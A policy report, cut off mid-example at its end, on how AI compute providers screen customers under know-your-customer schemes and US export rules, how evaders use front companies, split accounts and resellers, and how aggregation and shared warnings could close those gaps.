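# Measures to make customer screening by compute providers harder to evade

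## How compute providers screen customers and where the screening fails

Compute providers, which rent out AI chips, screen customers to find out who they are and whether the provider may serve them. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months. Few developers can afford to build and maintain a data center for that, so most rent. A government that wants to keep this computing power from a foreign army, or to know who is training the largest models, therefore depends a good deal on what providers know about their customers. The screening is usually called know-your-customer, or KYC, a term from banking, where the law has long required banks to establish whose money they handle.

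Customers who expect to be refused have reasons to hide who they are, how much compute they use or where the work ends up. How well they can hide these things depends on what the provider checks, and until recently US law mostly let providers decide that themselves.

### What is for rent, and what the provider can see

A compute provider keeps chips in a data center and sells time on them. The customer connects over the internet, installs its own software and pays by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour). US regulators call this infrastructure as a service. Only a few firms can supply enough chips for the largest models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and the chip designer Nvidia. Smaller clouds and GPU marketplaces also rent out chips (GPUs are the graphics processors that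 run most AI work), as do resellers, who rent chips from one provider and rent them on to their own customers.

Small customers open an account online, while large ones talk to a sales team. Egan and Heim point out that an order worth tens of millions of dollars is rarely an on-demand purchase, and that chips are scarce enough that buyers have to request them in advance. So a provider normally knows about a very large job before it starts.

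What the customer does with the chips is much harder to know. Providers promise privacy, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. What they do have is the bill. It shows the type of chip, the number and the hours, and from these the provider can estimate the total computing done, in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation):

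total FLOP = chips × seconds × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak in use

A customer who rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, can perform at most about 7.8 × 10^25 operations. If the training software keeps the chips at 40% of their peak, the total is about 3 × 10^25. The bill does not show that percentage, so a provider working from the bill alone can calculate only the maximum. The provider also cannot tell from chip-hours whether the customer was training a new model or running an old one for paying users. Egan and Heim hope that the way a customer wants its chips networked will help distinguish the two, since they tend to need different clusters.

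### The check, step by step

A full KYC check has six steps.

1. The provider identifies the customer. For a company, Egan and Heim would have it collect the name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors, board members and a tax number or equivalent.
2. It verifies those details against documents or government registries.
3. It finds the beneficial owners, the natural persons who ultimately own or control the company. The usual US definition covers anyone who exercises substantial control or holds at least 25 percent.
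4. It compares all these names with lists of people and firms it may not serve. The main US ones are the Treasury's sanctions list and the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive controlled American goods.
5. It records what it collected, how it checked, and whether it accepted or refused the customer.
6. It reports to the government whatever the law tells it to report.

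Screening depends mostly on verifying customers and finding out who owns them. A company registry can confirm that a firm exists and who directs it, but not that the firm intends to use the chips itself. Checking names against a list works only if the provider has the right names. A front company is a real, registered company that rents compute on behalf of someone whom providers would refuse. It will usually pass the check because it is not on any list itself.

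Few providers seem to have done all of this unprompted. In 2021 the US Department of Commerce asked cloud firms what data they collected before opening an account. Firms collected no uniform set of data but normally required an email address and a means of payment, according to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Two years after the request, Egan and Heim wrote that US providers still had no obligation to verify a customer's identity before providing advanced AI compute.

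### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim proposed making KYC checks a legal duty, but only for very large users. The checks would apply at or above a set number of FLOP, initially roughly the amount used to train the leading models of 2023. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have met the threshold. Government and industry would keep revising it, because better algorithms can produce the same capability with less computing, which is a reason to lower it, while a society better able to cope with AI might reasonably raise it.

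Providers would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access. For customers above the threshold, the provider would go through the six steps. It would also ask what the compute is for, look into any firm to which the customer sublets, watch for usage that does not fit the stated purpose, and share information about evasion attempts with other providers. It would report customers who fit a "high-risk" profile, based on factors such as being on the Entity List, having owners or directors with strong ties to a country of concern, having funding from an unclear source, or requesting far more compute than current leading models need. Separately, BIS would forbid providers from supplying above-threshold compute to firms on the Entity List without a license.

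Egan and Heim argue for controlling access to compute through rental because a provider can cut off a rental at any moment and already knows how much each customer uses, whereas a chip is out of reach once exported. For the same reason, they opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers. They expected that US clouds would lose market share under a ban while China built its own capacity or found access elsewhere.

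Egan and Heim expect customers to fall into two clusters, with most far below the threshold, a few far above it and hardly anyone near it. If they are right, the scheme will cost little, and a warning at 80% of the threshold will rarely affect ordinary businesses. Their description seems fair for customers who are not hiding, but an evader would try to look like several customers in the lower cluster, and the gap between the clusters would not expose this. Developers want one large, tightly connected block of chips, though, so an evader who splits a job across many small accounts loses some speed.

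This screening is modeled on US rules against money laundering, which have a mixed record. The Bank Secrecy Act required banks to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce this requirement from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reports rose sharply, but so did evasion, as customers broke up their transactions to stay under the limit. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime in itself. This record is decent evidence that penalties make firms comply, but much weaker evidence that compliance stops a determined customer.

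Banks also have international support that compute providers lack. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets common standards and publishes a list of countries that fall short of them. The Egmont Group lets 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information. Egan and Heim wanted something similar for compute in the longer run, because a scheme that only the United States enforced would push some customers to providers abroad.

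The scheme has two deliberate gaps. It covers compute used to develop models, while compute used to run them is left for later work. It also lets small, specialized models through, even though some already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons, because a threshold low enough to catch them would create too much paperwork for everyone.

### The law as it stands

For years, US export controls restricted the export of advanced AI chips but not the rental of access to them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of these chips to China. The license requirement depends on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) confirmed in guidance of May 31 that it applies to any buyer that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country in "Country Group D:5",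 the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. But in January 2009 BIS had issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in a third country without violating the export controls.

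#### The January 2024 proposal

The first attempt at a KYC duty came from concern about foreign hackers, who were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could identify them. An executive order of January 2021 told the Department of Commerce to make providers identify their foreign customers, and a second order, in October 2023, added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large AI models. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed one rule covering both.

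Every US provider would have had to run a written customer identification program. The provider would have had to collect each customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses used to access the account. It would then have had to verify foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, by methods of its own choosing, until it had formed a "reasonable belief" about who they were. The program would have had to specify when to refuse, monitor or close an account that failed verification. The provider would also have had to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used, and certify every year that the program was up to date, stating how often verification had failed. US providers' contracts with foreign resellers would have imposed similar duties on the resellers. Violations could have led to civil or criminal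 penalties.

This covered more customers than the scheme Egan and Heim proposed, but asked for much less about each one. It set no compute threshold, so it applied even to free trial accounts. Its weakness was that providers had to verify only foreign customers, and were to identify them from details the customers themselves supplied. The Bureau of Industry and Security evidently saw the problem, since it asked the public whether those details would let providers distinguish foreign customers from domestic ones. Some respondents to the 2021 consultation had already said that capable hackers would get around identity checks.

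The proposal never became a final rule, as far as the public record shows. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as neither enacted nor finalized, based on a copy from March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the October 2023 order, which ended the mandate for the reports on AI training and for most of the reseller duties.

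#### The November 2026 rule

The rule that did take effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), works through the chip. It came into force on November 19, 2026, as an interim final rule, so it binds at once while the agency still takes comments. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions by using data centers in third countries. The bureau's documents use "super intelligence" where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence", after an executive order changed the term.

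Under the new rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that provides a significant volume of compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. "Significant" means above 12,000,000 in total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined speed. Linked data centers count together, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Licensing officers will decide case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

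The duty to screen follows from the word "knowledge". In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and officials may infer it from a person's willful avoidance of the facts, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explained when it borrowed the definition for its 2024 proposal. A data center operator therefore gains nothing by not asking about its customers. The bureau also says explicitly that data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. The duty continues after the chips arrive, because a data center's owner or operator needs a license if the data center later starts to serve such customers above the threshold. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027,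 to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

The rule still falls short of a general KYC law. It covers only whether a customer belongs to a company from the listed countries, and does not address domestic customers who intend harm or who is training the largest models. Its reach inside the United States also appears limited, because it is triggered by an export or a transfer abroad, and neither occurs when an American firm buys a chip and runs it at home. Other parts of the rule may still change, as the comment period runs to January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites the points most worth contesting.

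The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend the export-control statute to remote access, so that the government could require a license for renting out chips remotely as well as for exporting them. It does not appear to have become law. Two members of the House introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Department of Commerce, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

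### Five ways the screening fails

A customer can hide its identity with forged documents or with a front company, which is harder to catch. Most of what a front company tells the provider about itself is true, and the 25 percent test for owners only helps when the owners on paper are the people who control the company. Egan and Heim expect people to keep hiding behind such companies even where the law requires owners to declare themselves. They suggest that government investigators do their own spot checks, which is feasible while so few customers need this much compute. Limits on anonymous and cryptocurrency payment can also help, because somebody has to pay for the front company's chips and the payment may lead back to them.

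A large user can also pose as several small ones to stay below a threshold. Any threshold creates this incentive, as banks found. A single provider can counter it with an aggregation rule, which adds up the usage of linked accounts before comparing it with the threshold. When the accounts are with different providers, no provider can see the user's total usage, so they need a way to share warnings. Government authorization tokens would go further. Providers would have to check these digital permissions before allocating a very large amount of compute, which would let one office see allocations across all providers, but only those large enough to need a token.

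A sign-up check describes the customer only as it is that day. Afterwards, the company may change hands, a modest project may grow into a very large one, or somebody else may take over the login. Repeated checks are meant to catch these changes. For the same reason, the November rule requires a license for a change in a data center's use after the chips have arrived.

When compute is resold, the provider may screen the reseller carefully and still know nothing about the reseller's customers, some of whom may rent out the chips again. In its 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that foreign resellers might not track their customers' identities at all, which left investigators with no one to ask. Reseller liability is meant to fix this by making resellers responsible for their customers, or the original provider responsible for its resellers.

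The fifth failure occurs when chips have been moved to another country or are controlled by someone other than the buyer on record, so that no honest provider is screening their users. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there, though companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt. Two technical measures are meant to address diversion. Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity and software, and location verification estimates where a chip is, usually from how long signals take to reach it. Neither reveals who is using the chip, so they help with screening mostly when someone has linked the chip to a verified customer.

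Evaders can combine these five methods. A front company may well rent through a reseller and spread its usage. Evaders need these methods only when a provider wants its screening to work, and the first decade of the Bank Secrecy Act suggests that many providers will not bother to screen properly until someone checks on them. Providers can be checked through audits of their records and through test purchases, in which a regulator's agent poses as a customer who should be refused.

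### Four questions for any measure

An evader who meets one barrier will look for the next gap, so assessing a measure requires four questions beyond whether it works against its own target. Which of the five failures does it fix? What does the evader do next, and is that slower, more expensive or riskier than before? Whom does the measure burden, including legitimate customers wrongly flagged or refused as well as providers and the government? What evidence is there that it works? The last question is the hardest to answer for compute, because the main US rule is only weeks old and most of the long-term evidence comes from banks.

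## Adding up usage across linked accounts

An aggregation rule has to specify which accounts count as linked, what to add up, and over what period. These choices largely determine who gets caught, and regulators have made them differently.

### Which accounts count as linked

The most familiar link is common ownership, where two accounts have the same parent company or beneficial owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, used this link in a limit on some large data center operators from allied countries, which could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside a group of close US partners. In calculating that share, an operator had to include chips owned by "all its subsidiary and parent entities", according to the unofficial copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. The bureau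 had reason to look at whole corporate groups, citing credible reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in other countries.

Customers can use front companies to hide that their accounts share an owner, so a provider needs evidence besides ownership records, though each kind can lead it to link unrelated customers by mistake.

| Link | What the provider can look at | Whom it may wrongly join |
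|---|---|---|
| Common owner | Company registries, customers' own declarations | Start-ups with the same investor |
| Payment | The card, bank account or firm that settles the bill | Laboratories whose university pays centrally |
| Project | Contracts and stated purposes | Members of a research consortium |
| Data | Accounts that share storage or pass files to each other | Companies that use the same data supplier |
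| Network | Rented chips that exchange a lot of traffic | A company and its software contractor |

Usage is easiest to add up when customers link their own accounts. The large clouds already let a company group its accounts under one organization, and Amazon adds up usage across the group when it calculates volume discounts, which gives honest customers a reason to link them. To find accounts that customers haven't linked, providers can apply the methods they already use to catch stolen cards and repeated free trials, mainly comparing payment and contact details. Those methods are aimed at low-budget fraud, so they probably won't connect a well-funded front company with its own bank account, address and staff to any other customer.

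Data and network links are harder to hide, because accounts that work on the same model have to exchange results. A provider can often see how much traffic passes between two accounts without reading its contents. But heavy traffic between two companies is usually ordinary business, so it is a reason to ask the companies about it but weak grounds for treating them as one customer.

Whoever writes the rule also has to decide whether indirectly linked accounts count as one customer. Suppose accounts A and B have the same owner, while B and C have the same payer. Treating all three as one customer catches an evader who varies which details the accounts share, but a single mistaken link can then join two large, unrelated groups. A provider with 10,000 business accounts has about 50 million pairs to compare, so even a method that wrongly links only one pair in a million will produce about 50 false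 links.

A sensible rule would have providers add up usage across accounts automatically only when there is strong evidence of a link, such as a declared common parent company. If the evidence is weaker, the provider would question the customers only when their combined usage would cross the threshold, so nearly all customers would avoid questioning.

### Chips held at once, or operations over time

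A provider can add up capacity or cumulative use. Capacity is what the linked accounts hold at the same moment:

capacity = sum over linked accounts of (chips held × TPP per chip)

Cumulative use is the most FLOP that the linked accounts could have performed over a period, going by their bills.

Suppose two customers rent H100s, an Nvidia chip that many AI developers have used for training. One rents 3,000 chips for 90 days and the other rents 750 chips for 360 days. Both use 270,000 chip-days, enough to perform at most about 2.3 × 10^25 operations. A capacity threshold of 800 chips catches only the first customer. A cumulative threshold of 2 × 10^25 operations in a year catches both, but only after 78 days for the first and 312 days for the second, when each has done most of the work. If the count restarts every quarter, the second customer never reaches the threshold.

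Egan and Heim chose cumulative use for their scheme, and it is a better guide than capacity to what a customer could have trained. But the provider knows the capacity before the job starts. The two measures have different weaknesses, so there is a fair case for using both. Providers could use capacity to decide whom to check before allocating chips, and a running total to catch customers who work slowly.

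Neither sum includes chips that the customer owns. A company with 2,000 chips in its own building and 700 rented ones looks to its provider like a customer with only 700. Egan and Heim left the possibility of covering companies' in-house computing to further research.

### The 12,000,000 threshold and "linked data centers"

The November 2026 export rule uses capacity. Its threshold is 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP, and for a single chip that measure is the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100, in its faster SXM version, lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes a shortcut for data containing many zeros. The export measure leaves the shortcut out, which halves the figure to about 990:

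990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

For Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP each, the threshold is about 330 chips. Because the threshold is based on capacity, a customer with 750 H100s is below it whether it keeps them for a week or three years.

The rule adds up computing by location. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies at a single data center or across "linked data centers", meaning facilities that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't stay under the threshold by spreading a restricted customer's chips over several buildings on one network. The firm advises operators with several sites to assess whether their sites count together, and whether to run computing for customers from the restricted countries separately. Operators thus appear to have some control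 over their totals, because they can change how their sites are networked.

It is less clear whether the operator has to add up usage across companies or for each company separately, because descriptions of the rule support either reading. In the rule's summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to significant volumes of compute supplied to "companies" headquartered in the restricted countries, but in the background section it refers to a significant volume supplied to "an entity" headquartered there. Morrison Foerster's account also uses the plural, while Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* uses the singular.

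Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in the same data center in a third country. If the operator adds up the chips rented by all restricted customers, the total is 1,000 chips, or 15.8 million TPP, and a license is necessary. If it counts each customer separately, both are at 7.9 million TPP and neither needs a license. Pooling makes the rule much harder to evade, because the operator does not have to work out whether two restricted customers are really one. But it also makes a small customer's access depend on how much unrelated restricted customers rent in the same data center. The bureau could settle the question when it revises the rule after the comment period.

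On either reading, usage by a front company registered outside the restricted countries doesn't count toward the total until the operator finds out, or should have found out, who is behind the company.

As Morrison Foerster describes it, the clause also does not add up usage across unrelated providers with separate networks. A customer who runs a single job at two such providers has arguably linked their data centers, since the clause covers digital links. But the license requirement depends on knowledge, and neither operator would normally know about the other.

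### A demand for 3,000 chips, split five ways

To illustrate the effect of aggregation, suppose a provider must carry out a full check on any customer above a general threshold of 12 million TPP. A customer who would fail that check wants 3,000 H100s, worth about 47.5 million TPP.

| How the customer rents the chips | Total compared with the threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One account | 47.5 million | Check required |
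| Five accounts of 600 chips at one provider, no aggregation | 9.5 million, five times | No check |
| The same five accounts, which the provider has linked | 47.5 million | Check required |
| Five accounts of 600 chips at five providers, each aggregating its own | 9.5 million, five times | No check |

Aggregation makes the second arrangement fail if the provider links any two of the five accounts, because two accounts together hold 1,200 chips, which is well over the threshold. The customer therefore has to prevent the provider from linking any pair. The lower the threshold is relative to the customer's demand, the more accounts the customer needs and the more chances the provider has to notice a link.

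Splitting chips across five providers, with 600 at each, defeats any rule that works inside one company. Even a provider that adds up its own accounts perfectly sees only a customer with 600 chips. The evader has to sign five contracts, pass five sign-up checks, and accept slow connections between the five blocks of chips. Only shared warnings or government tokens would close this gap.

Under the November rule, the total for the five accounts at one provider would depend on who holds them. If all five customers openly belong to one Chinese group and share a data center, the total is 47.5 million under both readings of the rule. If they are front companies from other countries, the total is zero until somebody connects them with the group.

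### An earlier attempt to count across suppliers

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added up chips across suppliers, though it counted chips sold rather than rented. It let exporters ship chips to many countries without a license, up to a yearly limit for each "ultimate consignee", the final recipient of the goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security set that limit at 26,900,000 TPP, about 1,700 H100s. Shipments by all exporters and re-exporters counted towards it, even if the chips passed through several intermediaries, so using more suppliers did not raise a buyer's limit.

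No supplier could see what the others had shipped, so the arrangement depended heavily on the buyer. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the final recipient had to provide a certification before anyone used the exception and notify the bureau once it reached the yearly maximum. The bureau also had to receive notice before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more, about 200 H100s. Officials would have known about large deliveries as they happened, but the running total for smaller ones depended on certifications and the buyer's honesty.

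Even with perfect reporting, the limit applied to each recipient separately, so a buyer with three companies not known to be linked would have had three limits. The limit also restarted every January and ignored chips the buyer already held, so a buyer could have received 1,700 in December and another 1,700 a few weeks later.

How well this would have worked is unknown, because the bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The design still matters as a precedent, since it shows that US regulators have been willing to write a rule that counts a total across competing suppliers. The replacement rule has no obvious equivalent for rented compute.

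### What banks learned from the $10,000 rule

The $10,000 reporting rule requires a bank to treat several cash transactions on one business day as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person. The bank has to count all its branches together, so a customer who deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $6,000 at another in the afternoon should appear in a report.

Each bank has to add up only the transactions it knows a customer made there in a single day. A person who deposits $9,000 at each of five banks triggers no report, and neither does one who deposits $9,000 every day for a week. Both commit the crime of structuring, which Congress created in 1986, if they split the deposits to avoid a report. The crime covers transactions at one or more banks, on one or more days.

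Intent was hard to prove. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a gambler who had paid a casino debt with cashier's checks from several banks, each for less than $10,000. He knew about the reporting rule and was plainly avoiding it, but the Court held that the government also had to prove he knew structuring itself was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year.

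The offense then became easier to prove and easier to misuse. Many small businesses handle cash and have innocent reasons for keeping deposits small, such as an insurance policy that covers only a limited amount of cash on the premises. In 2017 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the US tax authority, examined a sample of structuring investigations in which the authority had seized money, and found that the money came from legal sources in about nine cases out of ten. The tax authority had by then narrowed its policy, and in 2019 Congress restricted such seizures by law.

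Compute regulators could copy the division of labor between provider and criminal law with few new rules. The export regulations already forbid acting with intent to evade them, which seems to cover a restricted company that divides its rentals to stay below 12,000,000 TPP. No court has tested this, because the threshold is too new. Criminalizing evasion also has little effect on evaders abroad whom US prosecutors cannot reach, whereas most people who structured cash deposits lived in the United States and had bank accounts there that could be seized.

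The banking rule for companies with the same owner is a less suitable model. In guidance from 2012, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the US Treasury office that receives the reports, told banks to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent. A bank adds their cash together only if it has reason to think otherwise, for example because they share staff and premises or because one repeatedly pays the other's bills. This protects someone who owns two separate restaurants from having their cash combined. For compute, it makes more sense to presume that companies with a common parent are one customer unless they can show that they work separately, because subsidiaries have been a known route to controlled chips.

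### Whether a large training run still needs one large cluster

Thresholds on capacity assume that training the most advanced models requires large clusters of advanced chips, as the Bureau of Industry and Security stated in the AI Diffusion Rule. If so, an evader who splits 3,000 chips into five blocks gets much less training from them than from a single cluster. Otherwise, a threshold per provider does little more than inconvenience the evader.

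When developers train a model, each chip ordinarily works on part of the data, and after every small step all the chips combine their results before any can continue. If the connections between them are slow, the chips spend most of their time waiting. Since 2023, researchers have developed methods that let each group of chips work alone for many steps and combine results only occasionally. Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) reported in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* that a refined version of one such method cut the necessary bandwidth by about a factor of 100 for models with billions of parameters, with similar quality.

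Others have tried this over the ordinary internet. The start-up Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, in November 2024 on machines in several countries. Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, reports training a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) using volunteers' machines, and describes the run as the largest of its kind. A common approximation puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which gives about 6 × 10^22 operations for INTELLECT-1 and 4.8 × 10^23 for Covenant-72B.

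These amounts are small compared with the threshold. A single block of 760 H100s running at 40% of its peak would match the Covenant-72B run in about 18 days, without crossing the threshold or splitting the work. The runs over the public internet therefore don't show that somebody can train a leading model in scattered pieces, but they do show that splitting the training makes it less efficient, not impossible. Five blocks of 600 well-connected chips would also be easier to work with than the setup those projects had. If splitting wasted a fifth of the computing, 3,000 chips would do the work of 2,400, which many evaders would accept.

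Large companies also train across distant sites, but an aggregation rule can cover the way they do it. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had connected data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta over its own dedicated fiber network so that they could work on the same training job. Sites joined this way closely resemble the standard example of linked data centers. The rule is much harder to apply to separate providers connected only by the customer's software.

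The premise hardly applies to running a finished model. One copy typically needs a single server or a small group of them. A company serving many users runs many copies, and because these have little need to communicate, it can rent servers for them in a dozen places with almost no loss. The November rule is meant to limit both the training and the running of advanced models, but its threshold constrains training considerably more.

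### What aggregation costs

There seems to be no public estimate of what an aggregation rule would cost a provider. Adding up the usage should be cheap, since billing systems already total it for each account. Most of the expense would come from keeping ownership records current, matching company names across countries and paying staff to review doubtful links. A large cloud provider has such staff. A small marketplace may not, but if it has fewer than 760 H100s, no customer can cross a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP there alone. Exempting marketplaces of that size would save money for the firms least able to pay, but it would also leave unchecked the providers across which an evader could most easily split its usage.

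Disputes are harder to budget for. If a provider wrongly treats a start-up and another company as one customer, the start-up will want to know why, and the provider can hardly explain without revealing something about the other company. If the provider suspends access while it investigates, the start-up may lose weeks of work. The provider could limit the damage by letting the existing rental continue and freezing only new chips until the dispute is over, but this would give a real evader the same grace period.

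Common investors cause many of these cases. If ten start-ups each rent 100 H100s and one fund owns a quarter of each start-up, a strict 25 percent ownership test counts them as a single customer with 1,000 chips. A company can have four such owners, so its chips can be counted in four totals at once. A test based on actual control would avoid most of these problems, but a provider cannot determine control from a share register.

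A university is one legal entity, so adding up its usage can make it look like a large customer even when no laboratory is doing anything large. Forty laboratories with 20 H100s each come to 800 chips, or about 12.7 million TPP. The November rule does not apply to a university headquartered outside the restricted countries, but a general know-your-customer threshold would. The provider could count usage by project instead, with a named university official confirming which projects are separate. The research office would then have to know what every laboratory is renting, which is difficult at many universities because researchers still buy cloud time on their own grants.

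## Sharing warnings about customers among providers

To catch a customer who rents 600 chips from each of five providers, the providers have to share information about their customers with each other or with a third party that can add up the rentals. But they are competitors, they have promised their customers confidentiality, and most of the customers they would warn each other about are probably innocent.

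### Four designs

Providers could share a list of customers they have refused, or a database of warnings that a customer may be evading screening, with the reasons for each. They could also use a query service that reveals only whether another provider has seen a customer, or report all customers' usage to a central body.

| Design | Who writes | Who reads | What triggers an entry | How a customer could contest it |
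|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of refused customers | A provider that has turned someone away | All members, before they open an account | A completed refusal | Appeal to the provider that made the entry |
| Database of flags | A provider that notices agreed warning signs | Members dealing with the same customer | Enough warning signs to reach a set level | Answer the stated reason; any correction goes to all readers |
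| Query service | Nobody; each provider keeps its own records | The provider that asks | No entry; a new application or large order prompts the question | Difficult, because the answer contains no reason |
| Central body | All providers, at regular intervals | The body's staff, who alert providers | Combined usage above a threshold | Correct the figures, or show that two customers are separate |

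Suppose the customer with five blocks of 600 chips uses the same company name with every provider. A list of refused customers wouldn't help, because nobody has refused it yet. A database of flags would help only if at least one provider had noticed something odd. A query service would show the fifth provider that the customer has accounts elsewhere, but many honest companies also use several clouds to save money or guard against failures. Of the four, only the central body would see that the customer has 3,000 chips in total.

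If the customer uses five front companies instead, the central body sees five seemingly unrelated customers with 600 chips each. All four designs then depend on somebody finding a detail that the companies share, such as an owner or a bank account.

The list of refused customers is most useful against applicants who try another provider after one refuses them. It is also the simplest to run. But providers also refuse customers because of poor credit or a lack of capacity, so an entry that omits the category of refusal could harm a company that nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

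### A consortium of American providers

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, never finalized, that would have given providers an incentive to share warnings about customers. The Secretary of Commerce could exempt a provider from running a customer identification program after finding that it had a good enough program to deter abuse of its services. The provider would describe in writing which warning signs it looked for, how it detected them and how it responded, for example by questioning the customer, closing the account or notifying the police. It would also have to oversee its resellers.

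When deciding whether to exempt a provider, the department would consider, among other factors, whether it belonged to a consortium developing "privacy-preserving data sharing and analytics". The consortium would also help smaller providers with tools and expertise. Exempt providers would have to report updates every year, and the department could revoke an exemption at any time.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, studied how such a consortium might work. Its report, *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* (Kelly and Saade, 2025), draws on interviews, desk research and a year of meetings with a working group made up mostly of cloud providers. The group included a specialist in bank due diligence and met government officials once. Microsoft paid for part of the project. The study is useful evidence of what providers do and would accept, but it did not test how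 many evaders providers would catch by sharing warnings.

Providers said they start at sign-up by comparing an applicant's IP address, location, email domain, company details and payment information. If these don't fit together, the applicant may have to turn off software that hides its location or, at some providers, show an identity document to a camera. Full identity verification by an outside firm is rare. Later, the provider's software looks for unusual behavior, especially in accounts that are new, long inactive or similar to ones already caught. Staff then decide whether to limit, suspend or close the account. One member of the working group complained that attackers spread their work over several clouds, and that the member's company could see some of the activity on a competitor's platform but couldn't act on it.

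Kelly and Saade recommended that providers manage risk over the whole life of an account, not just at sign-up. They proposed that the consortium begin with US providers of all sizes, then cautiously admit reputable foreign providers and cybersecurity firms. Government agencies should be able to exchange tips with it but not be standing members, partly because the public might take it for a surveillance program. Staff would start by comparing experiences and passing on individual warnings, and later build an automated system.

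They also wanted the government to pause the identification deadline while providers set this up, and to let providers fix shortcomings before losing their exemption. The trade association i2Coalition (2024) similarly asked the department to promote industry-vetted programs before implementing the rule.

Kelly and Saade favored federated learning for the automated system. Each provider would train a copy of a shared detection model on its own records and send back only the changes to the model. A central server would combine the changes and distribute the improved version. They cited an experiment on malicious web addresses in which participants' detection improved by 8 to 15 percent on average.

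That result may not carry over to front companies renting AI chips, because there are far fewer known cases to learn from. Such a model also learns what suspicious accounts generally look like, so it can't show a fifth provider that a particular customer already rents from four others. Kelly and Saade also note that the exemption did not cover the duties concerning foreign customers who train AI models.

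The consortium was meant to catch hackers who briefly rent cheap servers. But someone hiding a large training job has to negotiate for the chips, so compliance staff at the largest providers could well achieve more by phoning each other a few times than by using a shared model.

### Comparing customer lists without revealing them

Two providers could find their common customers by exchanging lists, but each would then know whom the other serves. Replacing the names with codes from a public formula hardly helps, since either provider can run the names of likely companies through the formula and look for matching codes. Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that lets the providers find the customers they share while revealing very little else.

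In a small example, provider A has the customers Alder, Birch and Cedar, and provider B has Cedar and Dogwood. A common version of the method works like this:

1. Both providers use the same public formula to turn names into numbers. Alder becomes 2, Birch 4, Cedar 16 and Dogwood 21.
2. Each provider picks a secret number. A picks 3 and B picks 5.
3. A raises its customers' numbers to the power of 3, divides by 47 and keeps the remainders. It sends B the results: 8, 17 and 7.
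4. B raises these to the power of 5, again keeps the remainders after dividing by 47, and returns 9, 34 and 28 in the same order.
5. B does the same with its own customers' numbers and sends A the results: 6 and 36.
6. A raises 6 and 36 to the power of 3 and gets the remainders 28 and 32.
7. A sees that 28 is in both sets of results. It was third in the list that B returned, so the common customer is Cedar.

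The method works because the order of the two powers makes no difference:

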